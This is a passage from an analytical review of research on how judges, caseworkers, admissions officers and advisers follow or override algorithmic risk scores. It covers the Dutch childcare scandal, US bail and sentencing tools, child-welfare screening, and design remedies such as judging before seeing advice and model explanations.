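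The scandal is strong evidence that an agency can discriminate even when a person makes every final decision, but much weaker evidence about how individual officials respond to a score. The model's selections, the strict rules, the lost documents and the searches by nationality could all have harmed foreign parents even if no one followed advice selectively.

The office stopped using the risk model in November 2019, but it has since introduced another algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a large amount and might want help. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 parents had accepted this help by June 2024. In 2025 the national audit office warned that information from these parents could end up in fraud investigations, because staff who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes. Something similar had happened with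 the risk model's scores, which the office first used for checks meant partly to protect parents from mistakes and later for decisions about fraud.

### Civil servants after the scandal

In their third experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked 1,345 civil servants to choose between teachers. The civil servants followed the algorithm less than they followed the human experts, and they were not significantly more likely to follow a low score when the teacher was Moroccan-Dutch.

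The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination and biased algorithms. This would explain both results. Officials who had recently read about a discriminatory government model had good reason to distrust an algorithm and to take care when a decision went against someone with a Moroccan background.

However, the ethnic difference in the second experiment may have been due to chance, which would explain why the third did not find one. The third experiment was larger, so it should have been better at detecting a real difference. If adherence rates had been similar to those in the second experiment and the groups equal in size, a two-sided test would have detected a true gap of 3.7 percentage points about 60% of the time. The null result is therefore evidence against a gap of that size, but does not rule it out.

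The participants also differed from those in the earlier experiments. Civil servants may have more experience assessing files, or stronger habits of equal treatment. They may also have been more careful about how their answers would look, because after months of news about discrimination, an official could easily guess why a survey included a teacher with a Moroccan background. An official who avoids a biased-looking answer in a survey might still act differently at work, where there are dozens of names and nobody seems to be testing for bias.

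The researchers did not survey civil servants before the scandal, so these explanations are hard to separate. Repeating the experiment with officials in a country that had no such scandal, or with Dutch officials now that several years have passed, would help. There seems to be no direct replication from 2025 or 2026. For now, the only evidence for the ethnic pattern is one borderline result, which a larger experiment with actual officials did not reproduce.

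### Race and poverty in American experiments

Experiments in the United States provide stronger evidence that people use the same score differently depending on whom it concerns. In work published in 2019, Green and Chen asked online workers to estimate the risk that real defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial, and showed only some of the workers a model's score. Seeing the score raised participants' risk estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants.

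This can happen if people move further towards a high score when the defendant is Black. Suppose that people without a score put the risk at 40% for both a Black and a white defendant, and that the model puts it at 60% for both. If people who see the score answer 54% for the Black defendant and 50% for the white one, they have moved 70% of the way to the score in one case and 50% in the other. The model treated the two defendants identically, and people without it did too, so the gap of four points comes from how people used the score. (These numbers are invented.)

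Green and Chen had a group that saw no scores, so they could distinguish a biased response to the score from a bias that people already had. The Dutch experiments could not do this, but they varied only the teacher's background and kept the rest of the case the same. Green and Chen used the records of real people, in which Black and white defendants also differed in other ways, such as their past arrests, and participants may have been responding partly to those differences.

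Participants in the 2019 experiments were also poor at judging the model's accuracy and their own. That may encourage selective adherence, because someone who cannot tell whether a score is right must rely largely on whether it seems plausible, and a stereotype can make a high score seem plausible. The participants were all laypeople whose predictions affected nobody. Still, Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode release recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk, which is consistent with a similar pattern in real cases.

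In a 2020 study, Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan asked 340 judges to sentence a hypothetical defendant, described as either relatively poor or relatively well-off. Some of the judges also received a risk assessment.

| Defendant | Judges choosing incarceration without the risk assessment | Judges choosing incarceration with the risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | about 46% | about 61% |
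| Relatively well-off | about 60% | about 44% |

Both defendants had the same assessment, yet the gap between them went from 14 percentage points in the poor defendant's favour to 17 points against, a swing of 31 points. If each of the four groups had about 85 judges, the margin of error on that swing is about 21 points, so its direction is fairly clear but its size is very uncertain.

Skeem and colleagues suggest that the assessment changed how the judges interpreted poverty. A judge thinking about blame may see a deprived background as a reason for mercy, but reading a risk assessment turns the judge's attention to future crime, and the same background may then seem like a sign that the defendant will reoffend. Green and Chen later made a similar argument, that a score makes people care more about risk, but in Skeem and colleagues' study the effect depended on who the defendant was.

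The judges may also have interpreted the assessment in light of what they already believed. The same figure can seem worrying for a defendant without a job or savings, and reassuring for one with both. However, the experiment used a single hypothetical case, and judges in a real case would know far more about the defendant than whether that person was poor.

### Young offenders in Virginia

Judges in Virginia have used risk scores in sentencing since the early 2000s. Stevenson and Doleac reported in 2019 that the scores led to longer sentences for defendants with high scores and shorter ones for those with low scores. But judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, even though young people are more likely to reoffend and their scores reflected this.

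Judges gave a high score less weight when it concerned someone young, which is selective adherence by the definition used here. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame for what they do, so prejudice is not the obvious explanation. A risk score predicts reoffending and does not measure blame, so a judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence would be unjust.

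This leniency limited what the scores could achieve, because age is one of the most useful predictors of reoffending and judges were largely unwilling to punish people for being young. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending. They also argue that earlier studies may have exaggerated how badly judges predict crime. If a judge releases a high-risk teenager out of mercy, a researcher who assumes that judges care only about risk will record the release as a prediction error.

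Poverty and youth can both make an offender seem more likely to reoffend but less to blame. In the experiment by Skeem and colleagues, judges appeared to treat poverty as a reason for mercy without a risk assessment, but treated it as a reason for prison with one. In Virginia, youth remained a reason for mercy. The long legal tradition of leniency towards the young may have protected them. Judges have less guidance about poverty, so their view of it may change more easily when they read a score. But the poverty result comes from a single hypothetical case and the youth result from real courts, so the difference may have other causes.

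When officials follow a score more closely for one group than for another, an agency cannot assume that they are prejudiced, or that the remedy is to make them follow it equally for everyone. In Virginia, equal adherence would have meant longer sentences for young people. Asking officials to record why they departed from a score would help. A judge can write "the defendant is 19" and defend it on appeal, but few officials would write that they trusted a low score because the teacher was Moroccan-Dutch, and many might not realize that this was their reason.

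## How far experienced staff follow the model in practice

An official who departs from a score may be acting out of mercy, prejudice or better information, or may have paid the score little attention. Many of the experiments that found scores strongly influenced decisions used volunteers who knew only a short description of each case. Experienced staff have full files, settled habits and their own views about what matters, so a score may influence them less.

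### Two scores for the same college applicant

Lee and colleagues ran their admissions experiment at a highly selective US university in the 2021–22 cycle. Admissions officers had more applications than before and fewer test scores to go on, because the university had made tests optional during the pandemic. The researchers built two models that estimated each applicant's chance of admission from school records, essays, activities and personal details. They trained one on the 2020–21 cycle and the other on that cycle and the one before. On past applications, the first model ranked a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one 87% of the time, and the second did so 88% of the time.

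Officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, with 10 given to the tenth of applicants most likely to be admitted. For each of 19,545 applications, Lee and colleagues randomly chose which of two models' scores to show, and officers did not know which model it came from. The models' scores differed for 14,305 applicants (73.2%), by about two points on average. The researchers could therefore compare applicants whose higher score was shown with those whose lower score was shown, without using a model known to be inferior.

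Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. The 95% confidence interval is

0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.33 = −0.23 to 1.07 percentage points

An effect of one percentage point is sizable relative to the university's admission rate, which was only 5.44%. Among applicants whose two scores differed, the university admitted about 4.0% when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of 1.07 points would raise an applicant's chances by about 27%. The experiment rules out a large effect in percentage points, but it can't exclude the possibility that an arbitrary choice of model improved some applicants' chances by that much.

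The models' scores also differed most for applicants in the middle of the range, whom the university was likely to reject regardless of which score it saw. Lee and colleagues then looked at applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model, who had a much better chance of admission, and again found no effect on average.

The results by size of disagreement are less clear. In the paper, the effects for applicants whom the first model scored higher appear to have the wrong sign, which makes the pattern look more erratic than it is. The admission rates themselves, averaged over both directions of disagreement, are as follows:

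| Difference between the two scores | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Admitted when officers saw the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 3,880 | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 2,213 | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 1,156 | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 5 or 6 | 626 | 3.8% | 0.9% |

For all differences of two points or more, the university admitted 4.2% of applicants with the higher score and 3.1% with the lower one. The 95% interval for that gap is about 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points, so chance alone would rarely produce it. The gap is only weak evidence that the score influenced officers, because the two-point cut-off was chosen after seeing the results and the effect reverses at the largest differences. Still, it is a reason not to treat the overall result as proof that officers ignored the score.

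If the true effect is close to zero, officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have used it but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same. Lee and colleagues can't tell which, because there was no group of applications without scores. They point out that admission rates rose steadily with the score, but scores from a model trained to predict admission would show that pattern even if no officer looked at them.

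The university also gave officers little reason to follow the score. It described the score as a rough guide to which files needed attention, and no score led automatically to admission, rejection or a second reading. Officers also had recommendation letters, which were not part of the models' data.

### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect, were under more pressure to follow their model. From August 2016, it gave most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on the risk that the county would later remove a child from home or receive another report. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the screen showed "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

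A technical fault then let researchers study how far staff followed the scores when some were wrong, which they could not ethically have arranged on purpose. The system miscalculated some of its inputs, often by recording a zero where the family had a history, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate.

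Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. These extra investigations seem to have been well chosen, because the county opened a child-welfare case after more than half of the investigations where the score should have been higher, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

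Staff could have produced these results without realising that the score was wrong. They could hear the caller's account and look up the family's correct records, and anyone who relied on those and ignored the tool would have seemed to correct its mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues reject the explanation that staff ignored the tool, because the cases staff chose changed when it was introduced. The share of all reports investigated stayed at about 45%, but among cases that deserved the mandatory label it rose from 58% to 71%.

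However, these high-risk cases were about equally likely to get an investigation whether the displayed score was correct or far too low. If the displayed score had caused the rise from 58% to 71%, the rate should not have risen for cases with a wrongly low score. Perhaps the tool prompted staff to study families' records more closely in general, or perhaps something else changed in August 2016. The similar rates are good evidence that staff did not defer blindly to the scores, but they also make it less clear how the tool influenced staff.

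Staff investigated more than half of the families that the system had wrongly labelled mandatory, even though the correct records were available to them. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since their true scores were often close to the displayed ones. Needing a supervisor's approval may also have discouraged staff from dismissing a report.

### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

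Staff also departed from the tool in ways that affected Black and white families differently. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child in the tool's high-risk group. The county then sent the researchers corrected data, and they repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

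| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

In the original data, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 for staff using it, so the main result held after the correction. Relying on the tool alone would also have meant investigating more children of both races, which makes a large gap in percentage points more likely. But the relative gap was also larger. With the tool alone, Black children would have been investigated 36% more often than white children, compared with 16% more often when staff used it.

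After the tool arrived, staff in the first two rows kept roughly the gap their decisions already had and did not adopt the tool's larger one. Their decisions did not become noticeably more equal, so the conclusion is more modest than the papers' titles suggest.

One reason is that the workers discounted some of the information behind high scores. In its summary of the study, the research group GroupLens (2022) describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker said a prison term ten years earlier had "nothing to do with what's going on today".

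A smaller racial gap doesn't show that staff made better decisions. In the original data, the tool was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%, judged by the outcomes the tool predicts. In the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. These outcomes are also an imperfect measure of staff decisions because an investigation can lead to a child's removal, and staff were trying to judge whether a child was in danger at the time, not to predict removal within a couple of years.

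### A tool that changed decisions without staff following it

The child-protection experiment in *Better Together?* has a stronger design than the Allegheny studies because its researchers randomly chose which families' scores staff could see. It took place in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five people met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. After someone read out the report, a team member usually looked up the score, which again ran from 1 to 20. Teams didn't have to use the score, but they wrote it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

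Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose teams could see the score. A broader measure of harm, combining six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, though that estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams investigated the same share of families as before and did not investigate more of the children with high scores.

The teams seem to have used the tool to understand a new report in light of the family's past, though a researcher who measured only adherence would have concluded that it had no influence. Their notes suggest they talked more about family structure and recent changes in the home. The model had no access to the new allegation, so a high score might reflect old problems even if nothing in the report suggested they had returned, while a low score might belong to a child with no history and a serious new injury.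 The teams knew this because their training before the trial had included examples of both.

### One judge in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* describes the first randomised trial of a modern risk score with a real judge. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk numbered new cases in sequence, and the judge received the PSA printout, including its recommendation, only for even-numbered cases. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes lawyers added details about the defendant's past, job or family.

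The first year's results cover 1,891 people:

| Judge's decision | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signature | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Cash bond under $1,000 | 132 (14.0%) | 130 (13.7%) |
| Cash bond of $1,000 or more | 106 (11.2%) | 113 (11.9%) |

The two columns are almost identical. The margin of error on the share released with a signature is about four percentage points, so a modest effect is possible. With the PSA, the judge released women on a signature slightly more often (84% against 79%) and men slightly less often (72% against 74%), but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

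*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the judge's decisions nevertheless matched the recommendations about 70% of the time. The printout barely changed the overall pattern of decisions, so the judge would probably have agreed with most of those recommendations anyway.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* finds that the PSA did not make the judge's cash-bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the PSA's recommendations, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions less accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that following the PSA's recommendations would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. The judge in this court therefore had good reason to resist some of the tool's advice.

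Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. The first conclusion fits most of the field studies. The second is harder to establish, because a tool can mislead a judge in some cases and help in others without changing the average. The trial also had only one judge. It included enough cases to give a fairly precise estimate for that judge, but it cannot show how much another judge would differ.

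### The quality of overrides

Overriding a model's recommendations is useful only when those recommendations are wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied this in a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges see a risk assessment and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges responded to the recommendation, and release rates fell sharply at the score where it changed from release to detention. But they also often overrode it, for defendants with low scores as well as high ones.

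Judges who release more people usually see more missed court dates and new arrests, so simply comparing their mistakes would confuse leniency with poor judgement. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 18% of those released miss court or are arrested again. If the algorithm had released the 700 with the lowest risk scores and only 16% had missed court or been arrested again, the judge's overrides made the choice of whom to release worse.

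As in other court records, outcomes are missing for defendants the judge jailed. The court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could learn how similar defendants with low scores behave from the records of more lenient judges who released them. They then extended the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone with a score below a given level.

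On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The more accurate and less accurate judges had similar years of experience. They overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate judges gave more to mental health,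 drug use and money. The more accurate judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

These results depend on misconduct being the right standard. The law in this city requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the standard is fairer here than in sentencing. A judge who released a riskier defendant so that person could keep a job would still count as making a mistake. The results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants, so a few unusual priorities probably don't explain them.

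The findings from Wisconsin and the mid-Atlantic city don't necessarily conflict, because the studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the number of releases fixed and compared whom the judge and the algorithm would release. In Wisconsin, the PSA did worse partly because it recommended cash bail too often, which can happen even when a tool ranks defendants well.

The Allegheny results are also compatible with staff elsewhere overriding models poorly. Hotline staff noticed when a score was miscalculated, and they could reach the correct records in a few clicks. Improving on a correctly calculated score is much harder, because staff need information that the model lacks and must be able to tell which of it matters.

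### Judges who never looked

Some officials do not use the tools available to them at all. In 2020, Pennsylvania introduced an instrument that estimates the chance of a new conviction within three years of release from prison. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal judges in the state, along with probation officers and sentencing commission staff. Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected their decision.

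Distrust of algorithms does not explain very well why judges ignored the risk tool. Several judges worried about racial bias or about reducing a person to a number, but most wanted more data when sentencing, and even some who strongly supported other risk tools ignored this one.

The main problem was that judges got little they could use from the instrument. After years of public criticism, the commission had removed the risk score from the form judges saw. The form now showed only "Additional Information" for people with a low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" meant that the judge should consider ordering a background report, which the commission hoped would help identify people for alternatives to prison. But judges already had firm habits about when to order these reports, and in some counties the reports contained little that a judge could not learn by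 asking the defendant. Ordering one could also keep a low-risk person in jail for another 60 days or more.

Many judges did not know where the recommendation was on the form. One telephoned a supervising judge during the interview to check that the instrument existed. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it.

Only 17% of the judges whom Pruss approached took part, and judges may prefer to say that no formula influences them. But the volunteers were probably more interested in risk tools than most of their colleagues, and the commission's figures showed no change in how often judges ordered reports. The Pennsylvania case is therefore good evidence that the tool had no influence, but weaker evidence of how judges respond to a risk score, since they never saw one.

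### Advisers who knew more than the model

College advisers at Georgia State University found more use for a tool that flagged students at academic risk. In a randomised trial that began in 2016, 520 first-year students had specially trained advisers who used the alerts and regularly reviewed each student's plan. Another 517 had the usual advisers. After six years, the graduation rate was seven percentage points higher in the first group.

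In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the advisers' work relied on information unavailable to the algorithm. Five advisers had recorded what they did in 5,269 meetings, choosing from a list of 20 actions such as correcting a schedule or suggesting career counselling. The researchers tested whether each action was still related to a student's later results after accounting for the data available to an algorithm. If an adviser helps only one of two students with identical records, and the later results of such pairs differ consistently, the adviser may have noticed something missing from the records.

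Five kinds of action passed the test. From this, the researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' actions could have been expertly targeted. In their notes, the advisers mention money problems, family circumstances and career plans, which fits this explanation.

The estimate is closer to an upper limit than a measurement. An adviser's action can be related to later results because it helped, because it harmed, or because the adviser chose students who would have done well or badly anyway. Schechtman and colleagues prove that these explanations cannot be told apart using such records. With 20 tests at the usual 5% level, one would also expect about one false positive. The old risk scores were no longer available, so nobody can say how often advisers followed an alert. Georgia State was the only one of 11 institutions in the trial with a significant benefit, which suggests that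 the software alone was not responsible.

### How a trial can change the behaviour it measures

A trial that shows a score in half of all cases may not predict what happens when every case has one. Raji and Liu argue that a judge who sees a tool only some of the time may ignore it in order to treat defendants consistently. In their model, a judge's reliance is the chance of following a recommendation that the judge would not otherwise have chosen:

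reliance = baseline + a × share of earlier cases with a score

Suppose the baseline is 0.2, a is 0.4, and in 30% of cases the tool recommends cash bail for someone the judge would have released on a signature, while in the rest the two agree. With scores in half of the cases, as in the trial, reliance is 0.4 and the tool raises the use of cash bail by 0.4 × 30%, or 12 percentage points, in the cases that have a score. With scores in every case, reliance is 0.6 and the increase is 18 points, so the trial would have understated the tool's influence by a third.

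A trial can also overstate the effect of full use. A judge who sees many high-risk warnings may begin to dismiss them, because the judge is willing to detain only so many people. Suppose reliance starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.4 times the share of earlier cases with a warning, and that the tool gives a warning in half of the cases it scores. If the tool scores only half of the cases, the judge sees a warning in a quarter of all cases and reliance is 0.5. If it scores every case, reliance is 0.4. For the same 30% of cases, the trial would find an effect of 15 points, but full use would produce 12. Reliance may also fall because the judge sees the tool make mistakes.

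Raji and Liu applied these models to the Wisconsin data, simulating judges who saw the PSA in different shares of their cases. The estimated effect changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but barely changed for white men. Because the judges' behavior was simulated, these results don't show that the real trial was wrong. The original researchers had found no sign that one case influenced the next, but they tested this by shuffling the order of cases while keeping the share with a PSA the same. Raji and Liu point out that this test could not detect an effect of the share itself.

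Time matters as well as the share of cases. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such tools had dealt with the possibility that users change their behaviour as they gain experience. They divide the full effect of a tool into two parts:

full effect = effect at first use + effect of getting used to it

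Suppose a new alert at first leads doctors to make five more correct decisions per 100 patients, but the gain falls to one as they tire of it. A short trial would measure the gain of five and overstate the lasting benefit. It can also understate the benefit if people start out sceptical and learn when to trust the tool.

Experience with a tool can also change decisions made without it. The Wisconsin judge might have learned from the printouts to pay more attention to missed court dates, and then done the same in the odd-numbered cases without them. If the tool improves decisions made with it by six points and decisions made without it by four, a comparison of even and odd cases shows a benefit of only two points. If people instead lose skills by relying on the tool, their unaided decisions get worse and the comparison exaggerates the benefit.

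Wang and Baiocchi recommend assigning the tool to decision-makers rather than to individual cases. Some decision-makers would always have the tool, some would never have it, and others would start or stop using it at different times. This design separates the effects but gives less precise estimates. It also needs many decision-makers, so it can't be used in a court with one judge.

These problems affect some field studies more than others. The admissions officers saw a score for every application, so the share of cases with a score was realistic, but this was their first admissions cycle with these models. The Colorado teams discussed some families with a score and others without, so they could have carried habits from one group to the other. Judges in Virginia used scores less over the years, and the effect of the recommendations in Kentucky faded, so a longer trial would not necessarily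 find more influence.

### When staff follow and when they resist

Staff seem most likely to follow a tool when it leads directly to an action and departing from it takes some effort or explanation. In Allegheny County, investigations of the highest-risk cases increased when the tool was introduced with a mandatory label and a supervisor's check. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell at the exact score where the recommendation changed. The admissions score had no rule attached, and its average effect was too small to detect.

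But a recommendation alone is not enough to make staff pay attention to a tool. Pennsylvania's instrument recommended a step that judges saw no reason to take, and the Wisconsin judge made almost the same decisions with recommendations as without them. Staff pay more attention when a tool does a tedious job for them, as in Colorado, where it summarised years of family history that they had little time to look up during a meeting.

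Staff can more easily resist a model's recommendation when they have other information, and sometimes they make better decisions as a result. Allegheny staff could check the family's records, and the Georgia State advisers could talk to the student. The bail judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, but most used it badly, and years of experience did not distinguish the judges who used it well. Information seems to help when it bears directly on the decision and staff can tell whether it matters.

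These comparisons are between different agencies, tools and decisions, so the apparent effect of any of the conditions could have another cause. No study here randomly varied whether a score came with a rule, whether an override needed approval, or how much other information staff could see. Staff experience may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the Allegheny workers had learned to read family records before there was a score. Workers who have always had a score might be less able to notice when it is wrong.

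## Human review as a safeguard: design remedies and legal rules

Many laws rely on a human reviewer to catch a model's mistakes. Review improves on the model's accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. Designers have tried to help reviewers do this by changing when the model's advice appears, explaining the advice, and training the reviewers.

### Judging before the advice appears

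Reviewers who form a view before seeing the advice have something to compare it with. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this remedy and two others. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked which ingredient contained the most carbohydrate and what could replace it. A simulated AI gave advice that was right for three-quarters of the meals. In some rounds, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while in others they first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

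Designers call such steps cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt quick, habitual thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and deliberate pauses serve the same purpose.

| Meals | Right ingredient chosen without AI | Right ingredient chosen when advice appeared immediately | Right ingredient chosen when advice followed a forcing step |
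|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people rejected more of the good advice as well as more of the bad. The AI was right for three-quarters of the meals, and accuracy on those, calculated from the table, was about 72% with immediate advice and 67% with a forcing step.

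Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an agency that let staff choose their own design might end up with the least protective one.

This experiment does not establish that judging first works by itself, because Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing steps and found no significant differences between them. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the order separately in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They modelled their task on RisCanvi, a tool that assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials there reportedly disagree with the tool 3.2% of the time, although 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

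In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI contradicted the statements in one case. Half of the participants gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other half gave it after. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged before seeing its assessment were correct, compared with 37% of those who judged after.

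That gap measures the harm done by wrong advice, because the first group had not yet seen any. Judging first is a remedy only if it still helps once people see the advice, and here it mostly did not. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the AI's assessment and 32 (43%) were right afterwards, which was not significantly better than the 34% among people who responded to the assessment without judging first. Only ten of the 74 ended up with the AI's wrong answer. The other 32 settled on "medium", so the advice seems to have made people doubt a correct judgement more often than it persuaded them to adopt the AI's answer.

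The order also made people less accurate when the AI was right. In the two cases where it agreed with the witnesses, 63% of people who had seen its assessment judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not.

Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they did, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

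Judging a case before seeing the model's advice doesn't protect reviewers when the advice repeats their own mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a pathology study in which an AI's estimate sometimes matched an expert's wrong one, which reinforced the error. This effect is called false confirmation.

A first judgement may still be worth collecting because it gives the agency a record of what the official thought before seeing the advice. Court and welfare files usually lack this record. The agency could then send a second person the cases where the official changed their mind, or at least count them.

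### When an explanation exposes a mistake

An explanation should help a reviewer notice faulty reasoning. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) with 1,626 online workers, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered law-school admission questions. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that simply following it would not be the best strategy.

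On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence level were right 89% of the time. When the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, the figure was 88%, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. For beer reviews and admission questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

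Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the best evidence against the AI's answer whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with doubtful advice less often, but they could suspect the AI was wrong without knowing the right answer, and their accuracy did not improve.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) identifies conditions in which explanations do help. Across five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

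In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path had no detectable effect on how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, 50 by 50 squares, people accepted fewer wrong exits when they could see the path. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, because following them took almost as much work as solving the maze. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who used it accepted a wrong exit.

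The researchers think that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. They paid participants either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and people accepted fewer wrong exits for 50 cents. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a thorough check raises the expected payment by

0.2 × 50 = 10 cents

or by 0.2 cents at the lower rate. Suppose that solving a large maze feels like a cost of 15 cents and following a highlighted path like a cost of 4 cents. (These costs are invented.) At the higher rate, it is worth checking the path but not worth solving the maze. If the AI improves until it is wrong only one time in 20, the gain from checking falls to 2.5 cents and even the highlighted path is no longer worth following. A more accurate model may therefore get less scrutiny, and more of its remaining errors may get through.

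Bonuses made no significant difference in the experiments by Yin and colleagues and by Beck and colleagues. Paying people to check a model's answer is more useful when anyone who makes the effort can find the right one, as in a maze, than when they cannot tell whether a speed date went well or a reporting rule applies.

This also explains most of the conflict between the two sets of results on explanations. If the AI's path goes through a wall, people can see that it is wrong. Highlighted words in a beer review show what influenced the AI, but people still have to read the whole review to know whether its answer is right. When checking an explanation takes at least as long as doing the task, people tend to treat the explanation as a sign that the AI is competent and accept its answer.

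Explanations of risk scores can help judges catch some errors but not others. If a printout attributes a high score to two missed court dates, the judge can check whether the defendant really missed them, which would expose a data error like the one in Allegheny County. The printout would not show whether a correctly calculated score is a good guide to this defendant's behaviour. *AI Consilium* describes a similar limit in medicine. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

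### Training and feedback

Training can reduce some errors. In Skitka's flight simulator, training that explained automation bias led people to follow fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to report. The doctors in the 2025 trial in Pakistan had completed a course on AI and still did worse with faulty advice than with correct advice. That trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented a larger drop in performance.

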